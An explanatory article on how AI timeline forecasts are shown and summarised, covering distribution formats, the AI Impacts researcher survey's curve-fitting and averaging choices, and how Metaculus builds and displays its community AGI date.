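# How AI forecasting groups present their timeline forecasts

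## What does an AI timeline forecast contain, and in what forms can it be shown?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined milestone, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Academics, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish such estimates, and others use them to decide how soon to regulate, what to research or which career to take up. Nobody has the evidence to name a date with confidence, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates. The same probabilities can be shown as a curve, a table, a range or a single year, and each form may give readers a different idea of what the forecaster believes.

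The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) reproduces a graph in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Experts still give different dates. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. The two dates alone don't show how much the forecasters disagree, because Amodei gave the most likely years for one event and Erdil gave the date by which he thinks a different event is as likely as not to have happened.

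Six groups have published forecasts in forms different enough to be worth comparing:

- Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and averaged their answers into one curve for each milestone.
- Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast.
- A standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, which answers new questions every month, supplied the dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).
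- Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published reports whose authors build a timeline from a model and put their own probability distributions on the inputs they cannot measure.
- Epoch AI gathered ten published forecasts into one table in 2023.
- AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) comes from the small team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in story form, whose members also publish their own distributions.

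### Why the forecast is a distribution, and a lopsided one

A timeline distribution is a forecaster's probabilities for the different dates at which the milestone might arrive, including the chance that it never does. Ord's essay for Forethought discusses a distribution published by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 50% chance by 2030. He gives 10% to arrival within about a year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years off. Ord objects to summarizing this as "4 years" because almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years".

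A single number is also a poor basis for planning. Ord sorts Kokotajlo's probabilities by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of being right.

Kokotajlo's curve and most of the others that Ord collects are right-skewed, with most of the probability on earlier dates and a long tail of later ones. This is partly because the milestone cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible date. Even a forecaster with no theory of AI progress ends up with a long tail. Suppose she gives the milestone an 8.3% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. Her even-odds date is 8 years away, but she has put 10% of her probability on the first 15 months or so and 10% on everything beyond about 27 years. Later years get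 less probability because the milestone can arrive in them only if it hasn't arrived earlier.

Many forecasters also think that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year will fall. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do almost all mental work at least as well as people.) The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. Progress has depended on fast growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and neither can keep growing at its present rate for long. For instance, the supply of chip-making machines might hold growth in computing power to about 50% a year from 2029, down from at least threefold a year recently. So if AI has not begun to do AI research itself by roughly 2028 to 2032, the chance of AGI arriving in any later year drops. The article very roughly puts 40% on a fast scenario,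 30% on a medium one that ends before 2036 and 30% on everything else, and adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points from day to day. It also concedes that enough AI revenue might clear the bottlenecks, which would make a late arrival less likely.

### One forecast in every format

It helps to follow one forecast through all the formats, and an invented one will do. A forecaster writes at the start of 2027. Her distribution for the waiting time is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows the ordinary bell curve. The median wait is 8 years, and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 1.2. Her chance of arrival within $t$ years is then

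$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/8)}{1.2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. The end of 2030 is 4 years away, so $\ln(4/8)/1.2 \approx -0.58$, and $\Phi(-0.58)$ is about 28%. Sigma works as a ratio here. One sigma multiplies or divides the wait by $e^{1.2}$, about 3.3, so she gives roughly two chances in three to a wait of between 2.4 and 27 years. This is what she can publish:

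| Format | The invented forecast |
|---|---|
| Cumulative curve | A line that climbs from 0% at the start of 2027, steeply at first, and is still short of 100% in 2100 |
| Density curve | A hump with its peak in late 2028 and a long slope to the right |
| Quantiles | 10%: September 2028; 25%: mid-2030; 50%: start of 2035; 75%: end of 2044; 90%: early 2064 |
| 80% interval | September 2028 to early 2064 |
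| Probability by year | 28% by the end of 2030; 68% by the end of 2040; 82% by the end of 2050 |
| Mode | Late 2028 |
| Median | Start of 2035 |
| Mean | 2043 |

A cumulative curve gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. *Related Distributions*, in the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, defines it as $F(x) = Pr[X \le x]$, so its height always lies between zero and one. Readers only need to find a year on one axis and the matching percentage on the other. Subtracting two values gives the probability of arrival between those years. For example, if the curve is at 28% for 2030 and 68% for 2040, the probability of arrival from 2031 to 2040 is 40%.

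On a density curve, the probability of arrival between two dates is the area under the line between them. The height is a rate rather than a probability. In the invented forecast, it is about 8.5% per year near the peak, and the calendar years 2028 and 2029 each hold about 8% of the probability. A reader can see at once that the forecast is lopsided and which dates are most likely, but she has to estimate an area by eye to get the chance of arrival by 2030.

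The two curves contain the same information when shown in full, but often not in print, because the axis has to end at some year. If the invented forecast is cut off at the end of 2060, 11% of the probability is left out. The cumulative curve makes this visible by stopping at 89%. The density curve shows only a thin tail reaching the edge of the chart, which would look much the same if 3% were left out.

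A quantile is read from the cumulative curve by starting with a probability and finding the date by which it is reached. The 10% quantile, for example, is the date with a 10% chance of arrival by then. Two quantiles make an interval. The 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile and leaves a 20% chance outside it. An interval's width depends heavily on its percentage, which chart-makers do not always print beside the band. The invented forecast's 80% interval spans 35 years, but its 50% interval spans only 14, from mid-2030 to the end of 2044. A reader who saw the two bands in different publications could easily think the 50% band came from a much more confident forecaster.

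A forecast can give the probability that an event will happen by a fixed year. This is useful to readers with a deadline. A ministry planning to 2030 can use "28% by the end of 2030" directly, whereas the quantiles would show only that the probability is a little over 25%. Quantiles are better for the far tail, which tables of fixed years usually don't reach. Epoch AI gives both side by side.

### 2028, 2035 and 2043

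The mode is the peak of the density curve, roughly the most likely year. The median is the 50% quantile. The mean is the average date, with each date weighted by its probability. On a symmetrical curve with one peak, the three coincide. The invented forecaster can truthfully say, from the same forecast, that AI is most likely to arrive around 2028, that it is as likely as not to arrive by 2035, and that the expected date is 2043.

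Her chance of arrival by the mode is only about 12%, by the median 50%, and by the mean about 73%. So even though 2028 is her most likely year, she gives an 88% chance that arrival won't have happened by around the end of 2028. The mean is so late because a few very long waits raise it. The 10% of her probability after early 2064 affects the average far more than the 10% before September 2028.

For a lognormal wait, sigma alone determines the ratios between the mode, median and mean. The mode is the median wait times $e^{-\sigma^2}$, and the mean is the median wait times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. With a sigma of 0.5 instead of 1.2, the three dates would be 2033, 2035 and 2036, and it would hardly matter which one she gave. The choice of summary therefore matters most when the forecaster is least sure. With a sigma of 1.2, a journalist who compares last year's mode with this year's median can report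 a six-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project lists several newspapers that compared its old modes with new medians.

### "Never", and other conditions

The invented forecast has a flaw common in fitted curves. Its lognormal distribution spreads 100% of the probability over future dates, leaving none for the possibility that the system is never built. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of that, and applies her old curve to the other 90%, the cumulative line levels off at 90%. Her chance by the end of 2030 falls from 28% to 25%, and her median moves to mid-2036. She no longer has a mean or a 90% quantile, because the line approaches 90% but never reaches it, and 10% of the probability has no date to average. She can't show this in a display that requires a date for every quantile.

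A forecast can state the chance of arrival separately and then give dates that assume arrival, which makes the dates conditional. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, where AGI counts as having arrived if the panel agrees that it exists. Assuming that it arrives, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" would drop the condition. If these figures were one person's, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, and the date with a 50% chance would be some years later. This calculation is only roughly right for medians taken over many people.

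Conditions can also appear in a forecast's details, where readers may miss them. In one question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates are now conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Readers who expect regulation to slow progress would need to add time to those dates, but a curve can't show them how much.

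### Uncertainty and disagreement

Forecasts from several people have two kinds of spread. The economists Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty as the spread of one person's own distribution, and disagreement as the dispersion of expectations across forecasters. A group can have a lot of one and none of the other. For example, if ten people all hold the invented forecast, each is very uncertain, but they agree completely.

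The two get mixed when someone averages many density curves into one aggregate curve. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, set out the arithmetic. If forecaster $i$ has mean $m_i$, variance $v_i$ and weight $w_i$, and $m$ is the weighted average of the means, then the variance of the aggregate is

$$v = \sum_i w_i v_i + \sum_i w_i (m_i - m)^2$$

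The left-hand sum is the average uncertainty and the right-hand sum is the disagreement. Take two equally weighted forecasters who expect 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Their average variance is 25. Each mean lies 10 years from the shared mean of 2045, which adds 100, so the aggregate has a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of about 11 years. Two forecasters who both expect 2045, each with a standard deviation of about 11 years, would produce an aggregate with the same spread, but they would have no disagreement to investigate. In the first pair, at least one forecaster has greatly overestimated her own precision, and a decision-maker would want to know why the two differ. The first pair's aggregate curve would show the disagreement as two humps, but with a few hundred forecasters the humps merge.

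Some bands show a third thing, sampling error, which is uncertainty about what the average would have been if more people had answered. Grace and colleagues warn that their 2023 band is narrower than their 2022 band because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. A reader who mistook the band for the range of expert opinion would wrongly conclude that experts had moved closer to agreement.

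### The event, and four tests

Groups forecast different milestones, so dates in two displays may not refer to the same event. Even within one survey, by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of the automation of every occupation by 2116.

A display of a timeline forecast should let a reader recover four things:

1. The chance of early arrival, meaning within a few years of publication. The invented forecaster's answer for the end of 2030 is 28%. Readers can find it on her cumulative curve or in her table of years and can come close with her quantiles. Given only "2035", they cannot begin to guess it.
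2. The chance of late arrival, with "never" included. For dates after 2050 her answer is 18%. The 80% interval helps a little, since it shows that at least 10% lies beyond early 2064, but it gives no way to separate 2070 from never.
3. The spread of opinion between forecasters. Every row of the table above fails this, as it must with one forecaster. An aggregate curve fails it too unless the individual forecasts, or some measure of how they differ, appear alongside.
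4. The event being forecast, along with any condition attached to it. Here the format makes no difference. The invented forecast never had a milestone at all, and its curves, quantiles and averages all came out perfectly well without one. Only the words next to a chart can supply it.

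## How do surveys of AI researchers turn thousands of answers into one curve?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running large survey of what AI researchers expect from their field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by writing to people who had recently published at top AI venues. The 2023 wave produced a 50% date of 2047 for machines that can do every task. People still cite that date, but it has been superseded by the 2024 results, which AI Impacts published in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

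The 2023 wave is still a good example of how the curve is made, because Grace and colleagues documented each step and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers with different choices. Each respondent typed three numbers and never drew or saw a curve. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's numbers, averaged the curves and drew a band around the average.

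### Three numbers from each person

AI Impacts asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. In 2023, the question about tasks received 1,714 answers and the one about occupations received 774.

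Each question also came in two forms, which the analysts assigned at random. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and supplied years: how long until a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance? The other half got fixed years and supplied probabilities: how likely within 10, 20 and 50 years? (The tasks question used 40 years instead of 50. This was a slip in an early wave that the team kept so that the waves would stay comparable.) Adamczewski lists the answers before any processing:

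| Question | All tasks: median answer (middle 70%) | All occupations: median answer (middle 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
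| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% (10% to 95%) | 10% (0% to 60%) |

Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. For all tasks, the median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put only a 30% chance at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40. Grace and colleagues find the same twofold gap after fitting and averaging the answers, with a 50% chance 17 years away in one form and 34 in the other. The gap also appears for narrower milestones such as automating retail sales. Only about 15% of respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of that in 2043 or later, yet the median probability given for 2043 was 50%.

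Respondents were randomly assigned to a form, so the gap can't come from a difference between the two groups. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines results of roughly 2040 and 2057 from the two forms, which the main chart doesn't show separately. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team noticed in early waves that the form affected the answers, and has kept every version of the questions since.

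The analysts corrected or removed some answers before fitting a curve. When people typed a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years, the analysts converted it. They removed answers from 196 people whose probabilities fell over time, because the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. They replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years.

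### Fitting a curve to three points

Three points don't make a timeline distribution. To get probabilities for the years in between and beyond, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its density after a wait of $t$ years is proportional to

$$t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}$$

where $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ stretches or squeezes the time scale. The computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of squared gaps, $\sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2$, between the probabilities a person gave and the heights of the fitted cumulative curve at the same dates.

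A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Suppose the invented forecaster with the 8-year median fills in the form, giving a 10% chance of arrival within about 1.7 years, 50% within 8 years and 90% within 37 years. The best-fitting gamma curve gives roughly 14%, 46% and 93% at those dates, which looks close enough. The fit is worse at later dates, which she wasn't asked about. She gives a 3% chance of arrival after 2100, while the fitted curve gives well under 1%.

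Adamczewski checked the fits for real respondents. The middling fits are acceptable, but he judges more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. In these, the curve passes through two of the points but misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which multiplies the respondent's odds of 9 to 1 by 777.

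He blames the squared-gap rule. Under it, turning someone's 90% into 99.98% costs the same as turning 50% into 60%, although the first change removes nearly all of her doubt and the second hardly touches it. He recommends the log loss instead:

$$-\sum_i \left[p_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\right]$$

The log loss penalty for the first error is about 26 times the penalty for the second, measured from the best possible score at each point. He also replaces the gamma with his own "flexible" curves, which pass through all three points. Their algorithm is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.

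Neither change affects the aggregate curve much. Adamczewski tried many combinations of curve and fitting rule, and none moved it dramatically. He says he doesn't fully understand why, given how lopsided some of the errors are. Most individual fits were decent, which probably explains much of this. But the raw answers are a better source for studying individual respondents or the chance of very late arrival.

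Like the invented forecaster's lognormal, a gamma curve assigns no probability to "never". Grace and colleagues entered a number of years for people who gave that answer, but found that their results didn't depend on the exact number.

### Averaging the curves

Grace and colleagues then average the curves vertically. For each year $t$ they take the probability on every respondent's fitted curve and compute the ordinary mean:

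$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The aggregate curve shows what someone would believe if she planned to adopt the forecast of one respondent picked at random. The curve for all tasks reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, while the curve for all occupations reaches those levels in 2037 and 2116.

So 2047 is the year for which researchers' probabilities average 50%. Later writers tend to describe it as the typical researcher's view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls it a "median estimate". The median answers in the table above point to 2043 for people who gave years and 2063 for people who gave probabilities. This mistake makes little difference at the 50% mark, because Adamczewski gets very similar dates for each question when he takes medians of the fitted curves, but it matters a lot more elsewhere on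 the curve.

In the raw answers about automating all occupations within 20 years, the mean probability is 12% and the median is 2%. Most respondents gave very low probabilities, and a minority who gave high ones pulled up the mean. Far enough ahead, a minority of doubters pulls the mean below the median. Adamczewski found this crossover for every milestone he plotted. Because the median curve starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, it always makes the forecast look more confident.

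He also plotted the spread of individual probabilities for all occupations in particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave probabilities near zero. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two big clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, with the average in between. For 2500, most respondents are nearly certain, but a sizeable group still isn't. Opinion on the tasks question is never this polarized.

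One alternative is to average horizontally, taking the mean of everyone's dates for a given probability. This fails because a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. In the raw answers for all occupations, the mean number of years until a 50% chance is about 784,000. Three answers of "never", from the roughly 390 people who got that form, would account for nearly all of it.

Another alternative is popular among people who combine forecasts. It converts each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back:

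$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean of odds is attractive because it is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean is. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second forecaster drops to 0.1%, a tenfold change, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the second forecaster has good reasons for 0.1% or is just overconfident.

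This calculation breaks down for this survey because it multiplies the respondents' odds. A single respondent at 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero and forces the group's answer to 0%. One respondent at 100% forces it to 100%, and if both are present the result is undefined. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and in almost any year many more have fitted curves with values that a computer can't distinguish from one or the other. Rounding also affects the two extremes differently. Computers can store a number like $10^{-18}$, but they round $1-10^{-18}$ to exactly 1, so a nearly certain answer can become 100% while an equally extreme answer at the low end stays above 0%.

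Adamczewski can get the method to run by capping extreme forecasts, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. But the choice of cap largely determines the result, so he doesn't trust the method for a headline result. He also found that, for both the tasks and the occupations questions, the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds with forecasts capped at 10% and 90%. He finds it strange to distrust extreme forecasts that much in a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

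He settles on the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether he takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He suspects this is a theorem but hasn't proved it. The proof is short for an odd number of steadily rising curves. A respondent gives at least probability $p$ by year $t$ exactly when her date for $p$ is no later than $t$. So more than half of the respondents give at least $p$ by year $t$ exactly when more than half of their dates for $p$ are no later than $t$. The two medians therefore give the same curve.

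That is convenient, but it isn't a reason to believe the result, and Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low". The occupations question shows the danger of using the median. If 51 of 100 respondents say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%. If two respondents then switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean rises only from 49% to 51%. When opinion has two clusters, a median curve can therefore rise steeply within a few years even if no respondent expected a sudden change. The mean reflects the size of both groups, although in this example it is near 50%, a probability that none of the 100 respondents gave.

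### Why the band is so narrow

The paper's main chart shows the aggregate curve, a random sample of individual curves as thin lines, and a 95% confidence band. Analysts compute a band like this with a procedure called the bootstrap. A computer draws 1,714 people at random from the 1,714 who answered the tasks question, allowing repeats, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then averages the curves of that new group. It repeats this many times, and for each year the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting average curves.

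The band therefore shows sampling error alone, and its half-width is roughly

$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities in that year. Suppose $s$ is 35 percentage points, which would be an enormous range of opinion. With 1,714 respondents the band reaches only about 1.7 points above and below the average. With a quarter as many respondents it would reach 3.3 points. If a million researchers with the same range of views had answered, the band would be thinner than the printed line, and they would disagree exactly as much as before.

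Adamczewski writes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would "cover almost the entire plot". He replaced the bootstrap band with one covering the middle half of respondents, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. In his combined analysis of the two questions, the band runs from 1% to 60% in 2048, meaning that a quarter of the answers gave less than a 1% chance by then and another quarter gave more than 60%. In 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%.

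This is a big improvement because readers could previously see disagreement only in the thin lines. AI Impacts pointed to those lines in its public summary and said that individuals "disagreed a lot", but readers can't work out from a few dozen overlapping lines what share of researchers holds a given view. They can from Adamczewski's band, though half the respondents fall outside it. He chose 50% because opinions vary so widely that the 70% and 80% bands filled too much of the chart to be informative.

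The band reflects differences in question wording as well as disagreement among researchers. People answered differently depending on which form of the question they got, and pooling their answers widens the spread. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. But wording can't explain the whole spread, because even among people who were asked in the same form how likely AI was to be able to do all tasks within 40 years, the middle 70% of raw answers ran from 10% to 95%.

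The researchers may not realize how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and only 10% said "a lot".

The January 2024 preprint also contained a third kind of band. Its opening chart marked each milestone with a dot for the 50% date and a bar running from the 25% date to the 75% date on the aggregate curve. Those bars combine respondents' own uncertainty with the disagreement between them, so they are far wider than the bootstrap band a few pages later. The captions explain both correctly, but a reader who skipped them could easily have confused the two. The journal version of October 2025 opens instead with a chart that compares the 2022 and 2023 dots and has no bars. This version keeps the gamma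 fits, the ordinary mean and the bootstrap band, although Adamczewski's reanalysis had been on AI Impacts' website since December 2024. AI Impacts plans to use his code for future waves.

The published charts also leave out more than a fifth of the probability in each forecast. They stop at 2100 for tasks and 2200 for occupations, but in Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the curves don't reach 80% until 2110 and 2843. There is little reason to trust a date like 2843 anyway, because half the respondents answered no questions about anything more than 50 years ahead.

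### One event or two?

The 50% date for all occupations is 69 years after the one for all tasks, though it's hard to see which occupation could be left if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was wider in the earlier waves (2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast "makes no sense".

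The earlier date, from the tasks result, gets most of the publicity. AI Impacts led with it in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the occupations data. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Only seven reported either result, which is a small sample, but six of them gave only the tasks result and one gave both.

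His solution is to treat the two questions as two wordings of one. He pools the answers, resamples the occupations group so that each question carries equal weight, and takes the median of the flexible curves:

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

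(The occupations date in the middle column comes from his rerun and is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The merged curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the originals. The switch from mean to median caused this, because a median isn't affected by how far out the most doubtful respondents are. Merging the questions can't have caused it, since that added people who expect much later dates. The bottom row therefore reflects two separate decisions, and a reader can accept one without the other. Anyone concerned about the chance of very late arrival has good reason to merge the questions but keep the mean.

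Adamczewski argues for merging mainly because readers will remember one number regardless, and offering two lets people choose the one that suits them. He adds that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are also far apart, so if they object to merging on principle, they should report those separately too.

The case against merging starts from the possibility that respondents had two different events in mind. Grace and colleagues list several ways this could have happened:

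- Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who got the occupations question had first considered four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Working through examples may have made the whole project seem harder.
- "Occupations" may have brought physical work to mind in a way that "tasks" did not.
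- Some people may have answered about when employers will adopt the machines, in spite of the instruction.

If any of these explains most of the gap, 2073 is an average of dates for different things, and the researchers as a group don't give even odds to any one event happening by then. The equal weighting is also a convention, as there is no evidence in the data that the two questions are equally good guides to what researchers believe. Someone who thinks that 2047 is at least reasonable and that the later date is muddled, as Mowshowitz seems to, would not want to give the two dates equal weight.

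"Tasks" and "occupations" are part of the definition of the event, so the comparison with fixed years and fixed probabilities is weaker than it looks. The fixed-year and fixed-probability questions describe the same event in the same words, so any gap between their answers must come from how people produce numbers. Adamczewski, who is only moderately confident in the merger, is right that a lone headline of 2047 misleads people. But a lone headline of 2073 would hide that one change of wording moved the 50% date by 69 years, more than the largest shift between any two waves of the survey, which was 48 years.

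## What do the dates and ranges from Metaculus and expert panels mean?

AI Impacts usually waits a year or more between waves of its survey, and each curve stays the same until the next wave. Metaculus takes forecasts continuously from anyone who signs up, so its date can change from day to day. One of its best-known questions asks, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In late 2026, the estimate was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters.

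Metaculus adds a range in brackets to the estimates in its lists of questions. A list from the second half of 2026, when the estimate was a little later, shows "08 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 - Oct 2036)". The range has no explanation beside it, so a reader could mistake it for the span of most users' best guesses, or for a span that almost certainly contains the true date.

### From the sliders to the headline

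Each forecaster on Metaculus draws a whole density curve. According to the site's FAQ, a square slider moves the curve's peak and round sliders change its shape. A forecaster can also combine up to five curves, each with its own weight, for example to put one peak in 2029 and another in 2045. The square slider sets the mode, but the site publishes medians, so the invented forecaster from the earlier examples would drag the peak to late 2028 and, if she got the shape right, see a median of 2035 in the table underneath.

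The site keeps each user's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number $n$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a date question, the site averages the curves using these weights and calls the result the Community Prediction. The method resembles the vertical averaging in the survey of AI researchers, except that the survey weighted every respondent equally.

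The weights let the date respond quickly to news. On a question with $N$ forecasters, about $\sqrt{N}$ new or updated forecasts can change the result substantially, or about 44 when there are 1,900 forecasters. If all 1,900 forecasts are still active, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight, and the oldest thousand together carry less than a thousandth of 1%. So "1.9k forecasters" is a poor measure of how many opinions the date reflects.

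Metaculus's second safeguard against stale forecasts hardly affects this question. By default, the site withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user reaffirms it. This question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so a forecast from the opening week would lapse in 2038, eight years after the current median date.

The published number can also move when nobody has changed their forecast. In the FAQ's example, Alex forecasts 80% on a yes-or-no question and Bailey forecasts 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws after the third. On the general AI question, a burst of new users with early dates would look the same as existing users moving their dates earlier.

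### The range is a 50% interval

The FAQ also shows that the range runs from the 25% to the 75% quantile of the Community Prediction. The table under the sliders lists a forecaster's median, her 25% and 75% quantiles, and the probability she puts outside the question's limits, followed by the same values for the Community Prediction. The site therefore calculates the range from the aggregate curve, not from individual medians. A copy of the general AI question from early 2025 confirms this. Its headline range was October 2026 to April 2038, and its table gave the same two years as "lower 25%" and "upper 75%".

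Half of the probability therefore lies outside the published range. If the curve behind the 8 November 2030 estimate was roughly lognormal, its 80% interval would have run from some time in 2027 to about 2050. That is over 20 years, compared with eight and a half for the published range. The estimate also specifies an exact day, which is oddly precise for a forecast this uncertain.

The site averages users' curves, so the range combines each user's uncertainty with disagreement among users. If a thousand users all submitted the invented forecast, the listing would give the start of 2035, with a range from mid-2030 to the end of 2044. The listing would be identical if each user were instead certain of one date and those dates were scattered in the same lognormal pattern. Readers could distinguish the two crowds by the spread of individual medians, which is zero in the first and 14 years between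 quartiles in the second, but neither the listing nor the table of quantiles includes that spread.

A question's page is much more informative than the listing. Its chart opens as a density curve, with dotted lines at the median and quartiles. A toggle switches it to a cumulative curve, where hovering over a date shows the probability of arrival before then. Readers can find the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 in a few seconds, but only if they open the page and notice the toggle.

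The page also lists "key factors", which are less useful. Several of the labels look reversed. For example, AI companies losing their funding is listed as something that would hasten general AI.

### Dates after 2199

Metaculus lets question writers leave the upper limit of a question's date range open. Forecasters can assign probability beyond the limit only if it is open. They need this option if they doubt that the milestone will ever arrive. If the event hasn't happened by an open limit, the question resolves as later than the limit. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy rocket resolved as "> March 29, 2022".

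The general AI question has an open upper limit. In the early 2025 copy, the last row of the table showed a 1.7% probability for dates after 25 December 2199. That row covers both "in 2250" and "never", a distinction that hardly matters for planning. The listing and the headline both leave the row out. The smaller charts can cut off far more of the tail. In the March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the small chart under the headline ended in 2079, 120 years before the question's limit.

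The full Metaculus page gives the chances of early and late arrival and describes the event in more detail than most forecasts do. Neither the page's quantiles nor the listing shows how much forecasters disagree.

### Four conditions, including a model Ferrari

The question resolves when someone publicly announces a single software system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test by text, image and audio, with judges who are trying hard to expose it as a machine.
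- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on a broad set of question-and-answer tests by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of problems from a programming test called APPS at the first attempt.

The system must also be "unified", which excludes a bundle of separate programs that each handle one task.

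One system has to meet all four conditions, so the forecast date depends on whichever ability comes last. If an AI system passes the written tests in 2027 but no system can build the car until 2034, the answer is 2034. That date could be too late for someone worried about office jobs, because it depends on progress in robotics. A forecast date could also be too early, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do many jobs.

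Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) is an easier question that often appears near this one. The two titles differ by the word "weakly". In the listing with the November 2030 estimate, the median for the weakly general system was 3 September 2027, more than three years earlier. A reader who sees only "Metaculus's AGI date" can't tell which question it comes from.

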